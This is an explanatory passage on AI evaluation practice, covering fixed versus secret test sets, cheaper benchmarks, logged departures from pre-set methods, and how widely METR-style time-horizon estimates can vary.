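METR runs the same software tests on every model it evaluates, six times per task, or about 1,000 runs per model. AISI kept its low limit of 2.5 million tokens on some hacking tests so that it could compare models over time. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. A fixed test can therefore be good for tracking progress but poor for deciding whether a model is dangerous.

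A company might reasonably refuse to spend scarce time before a release on old tests that almost every model passes. It could run them after the release instead, because they are meant to reveal drift. It could also use fewer questions. According to Hugging Face, researchers have cut the computing needed for simple question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For tests of AI agents, the reduction is only a factor of 2 to 3.5.

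A developer that fixes its methods in advance can still change them later and log each departure. Without a log, outsiders can't tell whether the developer followed its plan. In an entry for March 3, 2026 on its public time horizons page, for example, METR noted that it had corrected a statistical mistake that affected its measurements. A developer may worry that every such entry will look like an admission of wrongdoing, especially where breaking its own framework is illegal. It could give the full log to an outside reviewer and publish a summary.

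If a third party keeps the test questions secret, a developer can't easily train for them and attackers can't read them. But the developer would have to give outsiders access to an unreleased model, and it couldn't check for itself whether a bad result came from a faulty question. It might accept this more readily if a second outside expert could inspect disputed questions.

Keeping the tests secret is also difficult when the model runs on the company's computers, because the questions have to pass through them. For its private tasks on models with public weights, METR uses only hosting services that don't keep the data. A tester working with a developer would need a similar agreement from the developer not to keep the data. Readers also couldn't detect drift in the secret tests unless the tester repeated some of them on later models.

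*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* is an extreme example of how one figure can mislead when reasonable analyses give different results. The horizon in the title, equivalent to more than 800,000 years, is an estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. If people with better incentives could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the estimate for the same model would fall to 35.9 minutes.

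Companies could object that such a wide range is useless for making decisions and that critics will quote only the most alarming end. A company can manage the first problem by naming its main analysis in advance and stating how it will decide when other reasonable analyses disagree. It can't do much about selective quotation, but publishing only one figure invites suspicion too. Someone also has to decide which analyses are reasonable, and a result of 800,000 years is a good reason to exclude an analysis.

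A range can also show which findings are robust. In the post about Claude, the stronger human baseline moved the estimated date of human-level performance only from early to late 2026. When Hong and colleagues analyzed their trial with several statistical models, the pooled estimates were broadly similar, but the results for individual tasks varied.
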